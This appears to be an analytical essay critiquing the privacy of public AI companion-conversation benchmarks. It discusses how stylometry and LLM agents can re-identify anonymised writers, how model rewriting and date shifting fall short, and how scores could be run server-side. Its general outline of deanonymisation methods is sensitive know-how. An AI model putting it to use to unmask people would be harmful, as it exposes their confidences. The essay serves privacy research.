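A person's writing is recognisable even without names. People differ in their range of vocabulary, punctuation, sentence length and how often they use words such as "but" and "just". These habits appear in nearly every message, whatever the subject, and people are mostly unaware of them. A program can measure them in an anonymous text and in known writing by several candidates, then pick the closest match. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that also finds the candidates and collects samples of their writing.

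RealCompanion's team therefore had a model rewrite every message. Independent evidence suggests that this can make writers much harder to identify. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) measured how often programs picked the right author before and after an AI assistant rewrote a text. In personal blogs and workplace email, heavy rewriting reduced one program's accuracy by up to 66.5 percentage points. It had much less effect on news articles, where programs could still identify the author from the topic. Companion conversations may resemble blogs in style, but someone who talks every week about the same job and the same sister also has recognisable topics.

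How well rewriting hides a person's style depends heavily on the model used. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) describes a test in which a program tried to match rewritten personal narratives to the originals using only features of style. It matched 14.3% of those rewritten by GPT-5.4, 1.7% of those by Claude Sonnet and 1.0% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.3% by chance. Identifying a RealCompanion participant would be harder, because someone trying to do so would not have the originals and would have to use other writing by that person. But the longest conversations contain thousands of messages, so weak clues can accumulate.

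### The missing measurement

Behnam and colleagues acknowledge that removing identifiers "does not remove authorship". They say they report a measurement because "a corpus described as anonymized without one is describing an assumption", and they refer readers to an appendix for what an attacker could recover from the files. But the appendix contains only the datasheet, with no method, baseline or figures for such a test, so by their own standard their description of the release as fully anonymised is an assumption.

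The team could run a convincing test without much difficulty. They could give a program original messages from 100 users of the app, including one participant, and have it pick which user wrote a conversation from a different period. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time. Running the test first with only the names removed, and then with the words rewritten as well, would show how much the rewriting had helped. The test requires access to the original messages, and the release terms forbid outsiders to identify anyone.

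Some of each person's style probably survived anonymisation. According to the ethics statement, the release keeps the participants' "communicative style" because the research depends on it. The profiles also have six fields describing how each person speaks. The team built nine of the ten profiles from the conversations before anonymisation and repaired those profiles later, so these fields may describe the original style.

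It is difficult to keep a writer's voice while hiding who the writer is. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that attempts both. In a comparison of rewritten posts, 24 students judged those from this method closer to the original author's style than those from three alternatives. The closer match is good for readers, but it makes it more important to test whether a program can still recognise the author.

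Rewriting also leaves the facts in place, and search agents used facts to identify Anthropic's scientists. The team shifted each person's dates by a fixed number of days but kept the time of day and the gaps between messages. If a single remark about New Year's Eve survived the rewriting, it could therefore reveal the real dates of the whole conversation.

The rewriting also made the benchmark less accurate. A late round of rewriting changed some facts, so a test question might mention Tuesday when the message it was based on said Wednesday. An audit found faults in 51.3% of the questions, which the team then repaired.

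### Does the purpose justify the release?

Behnam and colleagues argue that a reply that ignores what someone has said about their health is wrong, so a benchmark without such material would test a different skill. This is a good argument for collecting the material, and it also justifies keeping long histories. Only 3.4% of the messages in a random sample depended on anything outside the current exchange, but the earliest message needed was typically more than 2,000 messages back. Similarly, AttuneBench could not test how models respond to emotion without emotional conversations.

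The argument does not justify everything in the release. To test memory, a model needs to recall that the user's sister is ill, but the illness does not have to be the real one. The team could have replaced multiple sclerosis with another chronic condition throughout, just as it replaced names. That would hardly affect a test of whether a model remembers. The clinical-style note is even easier to give up. It supplies one scored section in the part of the benchmark where models write their own profile and persona of each participant. (That part also fits badly with the release terms, which prohibit profiling any individual.)

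Some large datasets are tolerable because the average risk to each person is low, but that is little comfort in a group of ten. Someone who recognises a RealCompanion participant can read weeks or months of confidences, along with model-generated inferences about that person's mind, whereas recognising a WildChat user from a single conversation may reveal one or two private things. The RealCompanion participants at least agreed to publication, but Julian may never find out about it.

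Both benchmarks could work without making their conversations public. AttuneBench already has a public leaderboard, and RealCompanion accepts submissions from other researchers, so both teams could run other people's models on their own servers and publish only the scores. This would also make for a better test, because a model that has trained on the conversations can score well by remembering them, and Lubrano and colleagues cannot enforce their request not to train on a file that anyone can download. One of RealCompanion's main strengths is that outside researchers can check its labels against the messages. The team could partly preserve this by letting approved researchers read the conversations on its server.
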